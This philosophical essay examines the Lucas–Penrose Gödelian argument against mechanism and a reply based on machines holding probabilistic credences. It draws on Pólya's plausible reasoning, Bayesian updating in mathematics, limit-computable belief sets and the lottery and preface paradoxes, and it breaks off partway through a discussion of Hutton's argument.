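# Probabilistic Belief and the Gödelian Argument Against Mechanism

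## The Gödelian argument and the reply from uncertain belief

The Gödelian argument is directed against mechanism, the thesis in the philosophy of mind that a computer program could reproduce a human mind, or at least its mathematical ability. It starts from two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. According to the argument, for any program that produces truths of arithmetic, there is a true sentence that the program cannot prove but a person can see to be true, so the person is not that program. The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the argument its classic form in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Many logicians think it fails, though they disagree about where.

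One possible flaw in the Gödelian argument is its assumption that a machine can only prove a mathematical sentence or output nothing. People can also believe a sentence, more or less strongly, on evidence that falls short of proof. If a machine can do the same, it may come to believe its Gödel sentence even though it cannot prove it. We need to set out the logic before we can judge this reply.

### Formal systems and the two theorems

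A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a machine can check. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and the last sentence of a proof is a theorem. The standard example for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has basic axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. It also has induction axioms, which say that if zero has a property, and the next number after any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but a program can still tell whether a given sentence is one of them.

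Since a program can check proofs, it can also list theorems by running through all finite strings of symbols in order, testing whether each is a proof, and printing the last line of those that are. Logicians call a set computably enumerable if some program lists its members. Conversely, as the logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, if we take the sentences that any program prints and add everything that follows logically from them, we get the set of theorems of some formal system. This correspondence between programs and formal systems is why a theorem about formal systems can apply to machines.

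A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent system is useless, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states the two theorems roughly as follows.

- **First theorem.** If a formal system F is consistent and can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then some sentence in the language of F is undecidable in F: F neither proves it nor refutes it.
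- **Second theorem.** If such an F is consistent, it does not prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence stating that F is consistent.

Gödel's proof produces a particular sentence. He gave every symbol, sentence and proof a code number, so that "n is the number of a proof in F of the sentence with number m" became a relation between numbers, which a program can check and the language of arithmetic can express. Then, by a device called diagonalisation, he built a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of F, for which PA proves:

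G if and only if no number codes a proof of G in F.

If F contains PA and proves G, that proof has a code number. Because F can carry out any finite check, it also proves that this number codes a proof of G. F then refutes the right-hand side of the equivalence, and therefore G, while also proving G, so F is inconsistent. It follows that if F is consistent, it does not prove G. Since G is equivalent to the claim that F does not prove G, G is then true. Anyone can follow this reasoning, but it is easy to forget that the conclusion depends on F being consistent.

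G is a Π1 sentence, which means it says that every number passes a certain mechanical test, in this case failing to code a proof of G. Con(F) is also Π1, since it says that no number codes a proof of a contradiction. If a Π1 sentence is false, some number fails the test and F can prove that it fails, so a consistent F never proves a false Π1 sentence. Consistency guarantees much less about other kinds of sentences, and Feferman points out that some consistent systems do prove falsehoods about the numbers. Lucas writes that a consistent system proves only truths, which is wrong in general but harmless for the one sentence he needs.

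The second theorem comes from carrying out the same reasoning inside PA, which yields a proof of "if Con(F), then G". If F proved Con(F), it would also prove G, which it does not. The converse holds too, so G and Con(F) are equivalent inside F, as the philosopher Panu Raatikainen notes in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (2020). Accepting that F is consistent is therefore both necessary and sufficient for accepting G.

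G can still be proved in other systems. F with G added as an axiom proves it in one line. Koellner (2018) describes less trivial cases in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Second-order arithmetic, which is stronger than PA and also covers sets of numbers, proves Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. Third-order arithmetic likewise proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, which second-order arithmetic cannot prove, and so on upwards.

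### The argument in Lucas and in Penrose

The argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas 1961) can be stated in five steps, where "I" stands for anyone making the argument.

1. Any machine that someone proposes as a model of my mind corresponds to a formal system F, whose theorems are the arithmetical sentences that the machine can produce as true.
2. F is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic.
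3. So F does not prove its Gödel sentence G, and the machine cannot produce G as true.
4. I can see that G is true.
5. So I am not that machine.

Nothing in the steps depends on which machine it was, and Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of a mind.

He defends the first step by arguing that a machine has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. One can write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, so that any run of the machine can be read as a proof. He even allows the machine a randomising device, provided it only chooses among permitted moves, such as which number to add to both sides of an equation. F covers everything the machine could produce, whatever the device chooses. Raatikainen rightly corrects one detail. A bare machine has no Gödel sentence, because its outputs count as sentences only under some chosen coding, so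 the first step holds only once that coding is fixed.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step. Gödel's proof shows that if F is consistent, then G is true. To conclude that G is true, a person must also hold that F is consistent, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected early on that nobody may be in a position to be sure of that.

An obvious repair is to give the machine G as an extra axiom, but that produces a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Building in a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences for ever does not help either, because the routine is itself a finite rule, so the enlarged machine still corresponds to a formal system and still has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. Lucas describes the dispute as a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming a machine. Alan Turing had remarked that a person could only triumph over one machine at a time. Lucas agrees but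 thinks this does not matter, because he is asking whether the mind *is* some machine, and a single difference, however trivial, is enough to show that it is not the one named. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes a later passage in which he calls the argument a schema for disproving any particular mechanist proposal.

Lucas needs only one true sentence that the machine cannot prove, so his argument survives some replies. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), for instance, grants that a machine cannot prove Con(F) but holds that Con(F) is stronger than genuine consistency requires, and that PA can verify its own consistency in a sense that concerns actual derivations. Even if this is correct, F still does not prove G, and G is still true if F is consistent.

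Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture, which Koellner reconstructs. He argued that nobody can set up a formal system, perceive "with mathematical certitude" that all its axioms and rules are correct, and consistently claim that it contains all of their mathematics. Anyone who perceived that the axioms and rules were correct would also perceive that the system is consistent, which the system does not prove. But the human mind might still be equivalent to a machine whose correctness no human could know with that certitude. Gödel did not believe this, but he did not claim to have refuted it.

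Penrose tries to close the gap by starting from the reasoner's trust in their own methods. In the version that Penrose (1996) defends against his critics, F is supposed to capture every method of proof that human mathematicians could in principle come to accept as unassailable. A mathematician shown F then argues: "I do not know whether I am F. But my methods are sound, meaning they lead only to truths, so if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, the system F with the added statement 'I am F'. In that case the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and F′ does not prove it. Yet I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ was supposed to prove whatever I can derive from that supposition. So I am not F." Lucas came to say that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, whereas Penrose bases the consistency claim on the mathematician's unassailable belief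 in their own soundness. Penrose restricts the argument to Π1 sentences to avoid paradox, and considers an ideal mathematician whose errors are all correctable.

### The reply from credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a sentence, given as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). People often have credences about mathematics. For example, nobody has computed the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π, so a sensible credence that it is 7 is one tenth, even though the digit is not random. Here, saying that a machine has a credence of 0.9 in a sentence means only that its program assigns the number 0.9 to the sentence and uses it as people use degrees of belief, for example in deciding which bets to take.

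A similar reply is as old as the argument. Lucas reports that the philosopher Carl Hempel and the logician Hartley Rogers had both urged that a fair model of the mind must be able to make non-deductive inferences. Rogers imagined a machine that considers unproved propositions, such as Goldbach's conjecture or Fermat's last theorem (then unproved), sometimes adopts one as an axiom, and drops it if it leads to a contradiction. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006), the computer scientist John McCarthy similarly complained that Lucas and Penrose picture a program that only proves theorems in one fixed system, when a programmer could just as well write one that reasons about PA itself.

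Rogers's machine still sorts sentences into accepted and not accepted. With credences the reply becomes cleaner, and it goes as follows.

1. The incompleteness theorems limit what F proves. If F is consistent, neither G nor Con(F) is among its theorems.
2. A machine that uses F for its proofs need not confine its beliefs to what F proves. It can attach credences to sentences that it has neither proved nor refuted, and revise them as evidence comes in.
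3. There is evidence for Con(F), and so for G, that a machine can gather and weigh.
4. So the machine can have a high and justified credence in G, although F does not prove G.
5. If seeing that G is true comes to no more than this, the machine can do it too, and Lucas's conclusion does not follow.

The evidence in the third step is of a humble sort. Raatikainen lists the grounds on which a mechanist might believe in the consistency of a system without a proof: it seems to avoid the known paradoxes, it has the consequences one expects, and nobody has yet derived a contradiction in it. A machine can use the last of these quite literally. Suppose that it begins with a credence of 0.9 in Con(F), and reckons that a contradiction, if there is one, has an even chance of turning up in a search through the first billion derivations. It searches and finds none. By the ordinary rule for revising probabilities,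 its credence in Con(F) becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.947. Another search with the same odds and the same outcome brings it to about 0.973. If the machine has also proved that G and Con(F) are equivalent, its credence in G should move in step. At no point has F proved either sentence, and no theorem of Gödel's stands in the way of these numbers. (They also never reach 1 by this route.)

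The reply challenges the assumption that a machine can favour a sentence only by proving it. It does not dispute the first three steps of Lucas's argument, at least if "produce as true" means "prove". It tries only to remove one reason for thinking mechanism false, not to show that mechanism is true.

It is also easy to get wrong. *Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes*, a post on an internet forum, tried to get machines to reason about the integers without "Goedelian limitations", starting from the fact that a program can check a general claim number by number. Its author later added a note at the top saying that the post was wrong.

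Whether the reply succeeds depends on four questions. One comes from Lucas's answer to Rogers. Lucas would say that a program that computes credences is still a program, and that Gödel's method applies to whatever definite rules it follows. The question is whether some collection of sentences drawn from the credences, such as all those to which the machine ever gives a credence above 0.99, is the output of a formal system with a Gödel sentence that the machine fails to believe.

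The program's credences must also be reasonable. A program that assigns 0.99 to every sentence has a high credence in G, but an equally high one in its negation. Lucas worried that Rogers's machine might settle on the negation of G, since adding it to F as an axiom gives a system that is consistent, though false. So the credences must obey the laws of probability, at least approximately, and change in response to proofs, and the program must have a good reason for favouring Con(F). It is not obvious that any program can meet all these requirements at once.

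A version of Gödel's construction may also apply to a machine's credences. Diagonalisation works on any property of sentences that the language of arithmetic can express, and one such property is that a definite program gives the sentence a credence of at most one half. So there is a sentence equivalent to the statement that the machine's credence in that sentence is at most one half. If the machine's credence is higher, the sentence is false, and otherwise it is true. This raises the question of whether the machine has a blind spot that a person lacks.

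The remaining question is whether people are certain of the Gödel sentence G or only have a high credence in it. Lucas writes that we "see" its truth, and Penrose asks for unassailable belief. If a person has such certainty, a machine with a credence of 0.973 in G still falls short, and the gap between mind and machine is now one of certainty rather than proof. If the person also has only a credence, however high, it is hard to find any gap.

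## Pólya's plausible reasoning: evidence for mathematical claims without proof

The reply from credence assumes that evidence short of proof can justify belief in a mathematical sentence. Mathematicians rely on such evidence all the time, though they publish little of it. The classic account of how they use it is *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (two volumes, 1954), by the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya (1887–1985).

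In *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, the first of the two volumes, Pólya distinguishes demonstrative reasoning from plausible reasoning. Demonstrative reasoning is proof, which is safe and final. Plausible reasoning includes the way physicists, lawyers and historians argue from evidence, and its conclusions are provisional. Finished mathematics consists of proofs, but a mathematician has to guess a theorem before proving it, and guess the idea of the proof before working out the details. Skill in plausible reasoning is the ability to tell a more reasonable guess from a less reasonable one.

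People act on such guesses. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, quotes Henri Poincaré on squaring the circle, which means using a ruler and compass to construct a square equal in area to a given circle. The French Academy of Sciences refused to examine amateurs' solutions before anyone had proved that the construction is impossible, and Poincaré thought the Academy was right to refuse.

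### The patterns and Bayes' rule

In Pólya's basic pattern, a conjecture A implies a consequence B. If B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible but is not thereby proved, since B may hold for other reasons.

The pattern follows from Bayes' rule, the ordinary rule for revising probabilities. Write P(A) for the credence in A before learning B, and P(A|B) for the credence in A afterwards. The rule is:

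P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If A implies B, then "A and B" is true exactly when A is true, so the top of the fraction is just P(A):

P(A|B) = P(A) / P(B).

Since P(B) is at most 1, learning B never lowers the credence in A, and raises it whenever P(A) is above 0 and P(B) is below 1. If P(A) is 0.1, for example, learning B raises the credence in A only to 0.125 when B was already likely, with P(B) = 0.8, but to 0.5 when B was surprising, with P(B) = 0.2. This matches Pólya's view that a verified consequence counts for more if it was improbable beforehand.

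B provides no evidence if it was already certain. *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, gives the example of trains that run every 15 minutes on Mondays. If they run that often every day, seeing them do so is no evidence that today is Monday.

In another pattern, A and C are rival claims that cannot both be true. If C turns out to be false, A becomes more credible. The calculation is the same, because A implies that C is false. If the credences were 0.3 in A and 0.5 in C, learning that C is false raises the credence in A to 0.3 / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

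Pólya also held that a conjecture becomes more credible when an analogous conjecture does. This is harder to put in symbols. As Corfield explains, Pólya linked the strength of an analogy to one's hope of finding a common ground, a more general fact from which both conjectures would follow. Evidence for one conjecture raises the credence in the common ground, which in turn raises the credence in the other conjecture.

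Bayes' rule does not obviously apply to mathematics. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, the credence in A is no higher than the credence in B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the basic facts of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner would give credence 1 to every consequence that a calculation could verify, before doing the calculation, so Pólya's pattern would never raise a credence. Corfield concludes that a Bayesian account of mathematics has to drop the assumption that a reasoner sees all logical consequences at once. The laws then apply only to implications that the reasoner has noticed. This leaves open what credences to have before noticing them, which is the problem that formal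 systems of credence try to solve.

### Euler's sum of inverse squares

One of Pólya's main examples is a discovery by Leonhard Euler. Jacob Bernoulli had asked for the exact value of the sum of the inverse squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, but could not find it. Euler first approximated it as 1.644934, then guessed the exact value by an analogy with polynomials.

If a polynomial equals 1 at x = 0, one can write it as a product of factors of the form (1 − x/r), one for each root r. Euler considered the function sin x / x. It is not a polynomial, but it equals an infinite series that looks like one:

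sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

Its roots are π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. Euler treated it as a polynomial of infinite degree and multiplied the factors for each root and its negative:

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

If we multiply out the right-hand side, the coefficient of x² is −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². In the series, it is −1/6. The two must be equal, so the sum of the inverse squares is π²/6.

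Euler had no justification for extending the rule from polynomials to this function. The same step fails for the exponential function, which has no roots. He knew the step was daring, so he tested its consequences. The value π²/6 agreed with his earlier figure in every decimal place. The same product gave π⁴/90 for the sum of the inverse fourth powers, which also agreed with numerical calculation. When he applied the method to 1 − sin x, he got 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4, which Leibniz had already found. Leibniz's result was well established, so reproducing it was a test of Euler's method. Euler kept looking for a proof and eventually found one by a different route.

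The first numerical check was strong evidence. Suppose Euler's credence in π²/6 was only one in a thousand, and a wrong formula had a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing to six decimal places. After the check, his credence should have been 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001), or about 0.999. The one-in-a-million figure is reasonable because Euler did not choose the formula to fit the number. If he had tried thousands of expressions until one matched, a false match would have been much more likely.

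### Direction and size

Pólya thought there were rules for the direction in which evidence should change a credence, but not for the size of the change. Corfield explains that one of his arguments for this was mistaken. Astronomers had found Neptune close to where Newton's theory of gravitation predicted it would be. Pólya put the probability of this at 1/180, the chance that a random point on the ecliptic, the circle in the sky near which the planets move, lies within one degree of a given place. Since a theory cannot be more probable than a prediction it implies, the credence in Newton's theory before the discovery could have been at most 1/180. Pólya took this as a reason to avoid numbers, because 1/180 is far too low for a theory that had already passed many tests.

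The physicist E. T. Jaynes found the error, which was to use 1/180 as P(B). That is the probability of the discovery if Newton's theory is false and a planet lies somewhere on the ecliptic. P(B) must also include the case in which the theory is true. If the credence in the theory was 0.9, then P(B) was 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/180, or about 0.9006, and the discovery raised the credence to about 0.9994.

According to Jaynes, Pólya accepted the correction, but he also had other reasons. Two mathematicians with similar training can give different weight to the same evidence, on grounds that neither can put into words. Pólya inferred that nobody could build a machine that draws plausible inferences, because "a person has a background, a machine has not". If he was right, the reply from credence fails. Jaynes disagreed and presented his theory of probability as a design for a reasoning robot.

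Pólya's argument about machines seems weak. A person's background consists largely of things they have learned, and a program can also learn and store things. Corfield notes that doctors used to describe diagnosis as deep intuition, until programs could replace them in some situations. Pólya was right, however, that the rule for revising credences does not supply the initial credences, though this is as much a problem for people as for machines.

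Even the direction of the change is less certain than Pólya's pattern suggests, because the formula holds only if B is all that one learns. For example, every number divisible by 4 is even, but if I learn that a number is even by learning that it is 2 or 6, my credence that it is divisible by 4 should fall to 0. Mazur (2012), in *Is it plausible?*, describes a similar case in research. Proving a special case of a conjecture usually supports it, but the mathematician may also learn why the proof does not generalize, which may be a sign that the conjecture is false.

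### Conjectures that failed

In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat conjectured that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. The first five are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, which are all prime. Euler showed that the next one, 4,294,967,297, is 641 × 6,700,417.

A conjecture can hold in far more than five cases and still be false, as happened with one that Pólya himself made in 1919. It concerns how many prime factors a whole number has, counting repetitions. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, an odd number, while 10 = 2 × 5 has two, an even number. The number 1 has none, which counts as even. Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 onwards, at least as many of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd count as have an even count. For n = 10, there are five of each. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found that it first fails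 at n = 906,150,257.

Bayes' rule suggests that more than 900 million successful checks in a row are weaker evidence than they may seem. When n increases by 1, the difference between the two totals changes by only 1, so if the odd counts are ahead by thousands at one n, they are certain to be ahead at the next, whether or not the conjecture is true. Most of the checks therefore had a P(B) of 1 or close to it and added almost no evidence.

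Other counterexamples are too large to find by checking cases one by one. The number of primes below x is less than a standard estimate, li(x), for every x up to at least 10¹², and there is good evidence that this continues up to 10³⁰. But Corfield reports that the inequality fails somewhere before 10⁴⁰⁰, apparently near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Pólya's conjecture, like Con(F), is a Π1 sentence, so the same caution applies to a long search that finds no contradiction in F.

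### Gödel's view and the problem of small numbers

Gödel nevertheless favoured inductive methods in mathematics. He argued in his 1951 lecture that if mathematics describes an objective world, as physics does, mathematicians have no reason to avoid using induction as physicists do. He also thought they could accept a new axiom because of its verifiable consequences, even if it was not self-evident.

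MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, quotes Gödel's example of a claim about the digits of π, which is that for every n ≥ 2, at least one digit between the n-th and the n²-th is not 0. Gödel held that the probability of this claim converges to 1 as one verifies it for larger n. The logician George Boolos doubted whether such a probability makes sense, and asked at what n it would exceed 0.999.

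We can answer Boolos if we treat the digits as random. There are n² − n − 1 digits between the n-th and the n²-th. The chance that they are all 0 is one in ten for n = 2, one in 100,000 for n = 3, and one in a hundred billion for n = 4. After checking n = 2 alone, the chance of a later failure is only about 0.00001, so the credence already exceeds 0.999. But nearly all of this confidence comes from the assumption of randomness rather than the checking. The known digits support that assumption, since they show no statistical sign of being unevenly distributed.

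Checked cases alone may be poor evidence. Any number that people can check one by one is small compared with almost all numbers, so the checked cases are a biased sample. The logician Gottlob Frege complained, in a passage that MacFie quotes, that numbers lack the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for induction from instances alone, the probability that the next n cases all succeed after m successes and no failures is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). After a billion successes, the probability that the next billion cases all succeed is about one half, and the probability that every later case succeeds is 0.

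The best reply is that mathematicians usually have more evidence than confirmed instances alone, and may have reason to expect exceptions to be small. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ when k is greater than 2. Mazur shows how to estimate the number of solutions by treating the numbers as random except for what is known about them. There are about X^(1/k) k-th powers up to X, and so about X^(3/k) triples of them. The chance that the first two add up to the third is roughly 1/X, so the expected number of solutions of that size is about X^(3/k − 1). If k is greater than 3, this shrinks as X grows, so small numbers are the best place to look for a counterexample.

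The same kind of estimate gives reason to doubt the conjectures that failed. Near 2³², only about one number in 22 is prime, and primes are much rarer near the later Fermat numbers. For Pólya's conjecture, if each new number is equally likely to have an odd or an even count of prime factors, the difference between the totals behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, which eventually change sign.

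A reasoner can sometimes test large cases too. According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. If some map needed a fifth colour, almost every very large map would contain a copy of it and would need a fifth colour too. MacFie points out that such results let a reasoner use randomly chosen cases to update their credence in the general claim.

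Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis for decades before anyone could prove it, and they had several kinds of evidence for it. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. This function is closely connected with the distribution of primes. By 2001, Corfield reports, computers had checked the first 1.5 billion nontrivial zeros and another 100 million around the 10²⁰-th. But the mathematician Christopher Deninger thought the best reason to believe the hypothesis was an analogy with a related class of functions, for which André Weil had proved the corresponding statement. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports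 that the proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs.

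## Whether a reasoner with credences still amounts to a formal system

Mathematicians believe more than they have proved, but the first step of Lucas's argument assumes that the sentences a machine can produce as true form a single list, the theorems of a formal system F. According to *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, everyone in the debate treats "provable in F" and "producible by the machine" as interchangeable. But a machine with credences assigns numbers to sentences, so we have to decide which numbers count as producing a sentence as true. We cannot assume that some formal system will fit, because Raatikainen points out that many programs correspond to no formal system, however their outputs are coded.

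Gödel's theorems apply to the list only if some program can print it, it contains elementary arithmetic, and its deductive closure (the list plus everything that follows from it) is consistent.

Suppose a program gives every sentence a credence each day, and the threshold for belief is 0.8. A sentence is a *passing belief* if its credence exceeds 0.8 on at least one day. It is a *lasting belief* if its credence stays above 0.8 from some day on. It is a *certainty* if its credence is 1 on at least one day.

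### Which lists a program can print

The sentences that receive a credence above 0.8 on some day are computably enumerable, because a program can check more and more sentences and days and print a sentence as soon as it finds such a credence.

A program can print the certainties in the same way. If A and B both have credence 1, the laws of probability give credence 1 to "A and B" and to whatever follows from it, while a contradiction has credence 0. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* notes, a coherent reasoner's certainties are consistent and closed under deduction. If a cautious machine gives credence 1 only to what it has proved in F, its certainties are the theorems of F. Lucas's argument then correctly shows that if F is consistent, the machine never becomes certain of its Gödel sentence G, but this is compatible with the reply from credence.

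Certainty is also too strict a standard for belief. Someone with credence 1 in Fermat's Last Theorem should accept a bet that pays one dollar if the theorem is true and costs a million if it is false. Many people who believe the theorem would refuse.

Lasting beliefs are harder to list, because a credence of 0.9 may later fall. Consider a crude program that gives every Π1 sentence a credence of 0.9 and lowers it to 0 if it finds a counterexample. Its lasting beliefs among the Π1 sentences are exactly the true ones, including Con(F) and G for every consistent F. By Gödel's first theorem, no program can list exactly these sentences. This crude program still follows a definite rule, even though the rule gives no good reason to believe them.

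This matters for Lucas's answer to Rogers, whose machine adopts axioms only provisionally. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas writes that we can still "set about doing a Gödel on this system", and he adds in a footnote that it is enough for the added sentences to form a computably enumerable set. The set of all sentences that Rogers's machine ever adopts meets this condition, but the set of those it adopts and never drops may not.

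If the machine changes its mind about each sentence only finitely often, the set of sentences it ends up accepting is limit-computable. *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (Kaså 2017) studies a model of this kind, in which a sentence can be provable "in the long run", and considers what it means for mechanism. Jeroslow proved in 1975 that any consistent limit-computable set that contains PA and is closed under deduction omits some true Π1 sentence, a result reported in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji 2015). So Lucas is partly right when he writes that a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results. But his argument also requires a person to identify the missing sentence and see that it is true. Jeroslow's theorem establishes only that such a sentence exists, and the person may not know which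 set the machine will end up with.

The second incompleteness theorem can fail for these sets. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories*, describe a construction that resembles Rogers's machine. In its simplest case, we go through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order, starting with Con(PA). We adopt each sentence if it is consistent with PA and with everything adopted so far, and otherwise adopt its negation. A program can do this by trial and error, assuming each sentence is consistent with the rest until it finds a contradiction. The final set contains Con(PA), and PA proves that if PA is consistent, so is the final set. The final set therefore contains a statement of its own consistency.

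It also contains some falsehoods. By Jeroslow's theorem, it lacks some true Π1 sentence, and since it contains either the sentence or its negation for every sentence, it contains the false negation of that Π1 sentence. This is the kind of mistake that Lucas feared Rogers's machine would make.

A drawback of lasting beliefs is that the machine may never know which of its beliefs are lasting. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) similarly calls limit-computable probabilities "wholly unsatisfying" because nobody has a guarantee of how close the current guess is to the limit. But people seem to be in the same position. Lucas recalls that naive set theory had seemed to be common sense but turned out to be inconsistent, and he admits that arithmetic could conceivably turn out to be inconsistent too. If it did, he writes, we would replace our axioms and carry on with a new system that we believed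 was consistent but could not prove consistent.

### A lottery with a digit of π

A machine's beliefs may be inconsistent even when a program can list them. For example, the machine has credence 0.1 in each possible value of the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π, so it has credence 0.9 in "it is not 0", in "it is not 1", and so on up to "it is not 9". These credences all exceed the threshold of 0.8, so the machine believes all ten sentences. But arithmetic proves that the digit is one of 0 through 9, so the ten beliefs cannot all be true.

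The credences are coherent. The probabilities of the ten values add up to 1, and exactly one of the ten beliefs is false, which is the number of errors to expect from ten beliefs with credence 0.9. The problem arises when we ignore the credences and combine the beliefs. The credence in "it is not 0 and not 1" is 0.8, which is no longer above the threshold, and each further sentence lowers it by another 0.1, reaching 0 when all ten are combined.

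This is a version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Raising the threshold does not help. If it is 0.99, we can use a block of three digits, which has a thousand possible values. For each value, the machine will have credence 0.999 that it is wrong.

If we close the machine's passing beliefs under deduction, we get every sentence, including G and its negation. A formal system with these theorems exists, but it is inconsistent, so the second step of Lucas's argument fails.

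This particular lottery does not arise for lasting beliefs, because once the machine has computed the digit and found, say, a 7, its credence in "it is not 7" falls to 0 and stays there. But other lotteries may never end. There are sets of four sentences where PA cannot decide any one of them, whatever truth values we assume for the other three. The truth values can be combined in 16 ways. If the machine's credence in each combination settles at 1/16, then for each one it has a lasting belief, with credence of about 0.94, that the combination is wrong. One combination must be right, so these beliefs are inconsistent and Jeroslow's theorem does not apply to them.

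Lucas argues against mechanists who give up consistency that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, since everything follows from a contradiction, and that people do not do this. He also considers a machine with a "stop-rule", which rejects the longer of two proofs when their conclusions conflict. He finds this irrational because the machine would apply a rule of inference on some occasions but not others, merely to avoid an unwelcome result.

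His point is correct for a machine that accepts everything that follows from its beliefs. It would also apply to our machine if F, the system it uses for proofs, were inconsistent. But the ten beliefs about the digit don't lead our machine to accept every statement. To derive 2 + 2 = 5 from them, we need all ten as premises, and the machine's credence in their conjunction is 0.

By the laws of probability, the chance that the conclusion of a valid argument is false is at most the sum of the chances that its premises are false. A conclusion drawn from one premise with credence 0.9 therefore has a credence of at least 0.9. With two such premises the minimum is 0.8, and with ten it is zero. The same law covers every argument, so the machine needs no stop-rule and makes no exceptions. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, similarly treats conjunction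 as a "lossy" rule, unreliable for uncertain conclusions but still useful to some extent.

One could also define belief so that a reasoner's beliefs are always consistent and closed under deduction. This would help Lucas if the machine could still believe Con(F). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Hannes Leitgeb in which a belief must keep a high credence under any supposition the reasoner does not already disbelieve. This rules out believing "the digit is not 7", because that claim has a credence of one half on the supposition that the digit is 7 or 8.

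The proposal also rules out believing Con(F) when the machine's credence in it is 0.973, which is a problem for Lucas. A remote block of two digits of π has 100 possible values, which the machine treats as equally likely. Its credence that either F is inconsistent or the block is 77 is therefore 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.01, or about 0.037. Most of that comes from the case where F is inconsistent, so the machine's credence in Con(F) given this disjunction is only about 0.26. The machine could keep its belief in Con(F) if it disbelieved the disjunction, and so believed that F is consistent and the block is not 77. But it would have to do the same for the other 99 values, and its beliefs would then be jointly inconsistent.

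Douven and Williamson (2006) show in *Generalizing the lottery paradox* that many attempts to add conditions to high probability amount to requiring probability 1, which takes us back to certainties.

### Careful authors and Hutton's argument

People's beliefs can also be inconsistent without being unreasonable. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his book but writes in the preface that it must contain mistakes. One of its examples is R. L. Wilder, who took responsibility in his textbook on the foundations of mathematics for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein".

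Suppose the book contains 300 statements, the author has credence 0.99 in each, and the errors are independent. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the author should have a credence of about 0.95 that at least one is false. The author then has 301 beliefs, each with a credence of about 0.95 or more, that cannot all be true. In the lottery one belief must be false, whereas all 300 statements in the book may be true, but the beliefs are inconsistent in both cases.

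Makinson tentatively concludes that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not, so the author ought to change something. It is hard to see what, because dropping the preface would be overconfident and dropping a statement would mean giving up a belief supported by excellent evidence. By 2012 he was treating rational inconsistent belief as a real possibility and looking for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs. So if "belief" means credence above a threshold, a careful mathematician's beliefs may not form a consistent system either, and Lucas cannot require consistency of a machine that is supposed to resemble a mathematician.

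Anthony Hutton used probability against Lucas in *This Gödel is killing me*, first published in 1976 and reprinted in 2003. He tried to show that people cannot know that they are consistent, and first counted the nonempty sets of beliefs that a mind could hold. Given n propositions and their negations, there are 2²ⁿ − 1 such sets. Only 3ⁿ − 1 of them are consistent, because a consistent mind can accept each proposition, accept its negation or accept neither. That is 8 sets out of 15 for n = 2, and fewer than one in a hundred for n = 17.

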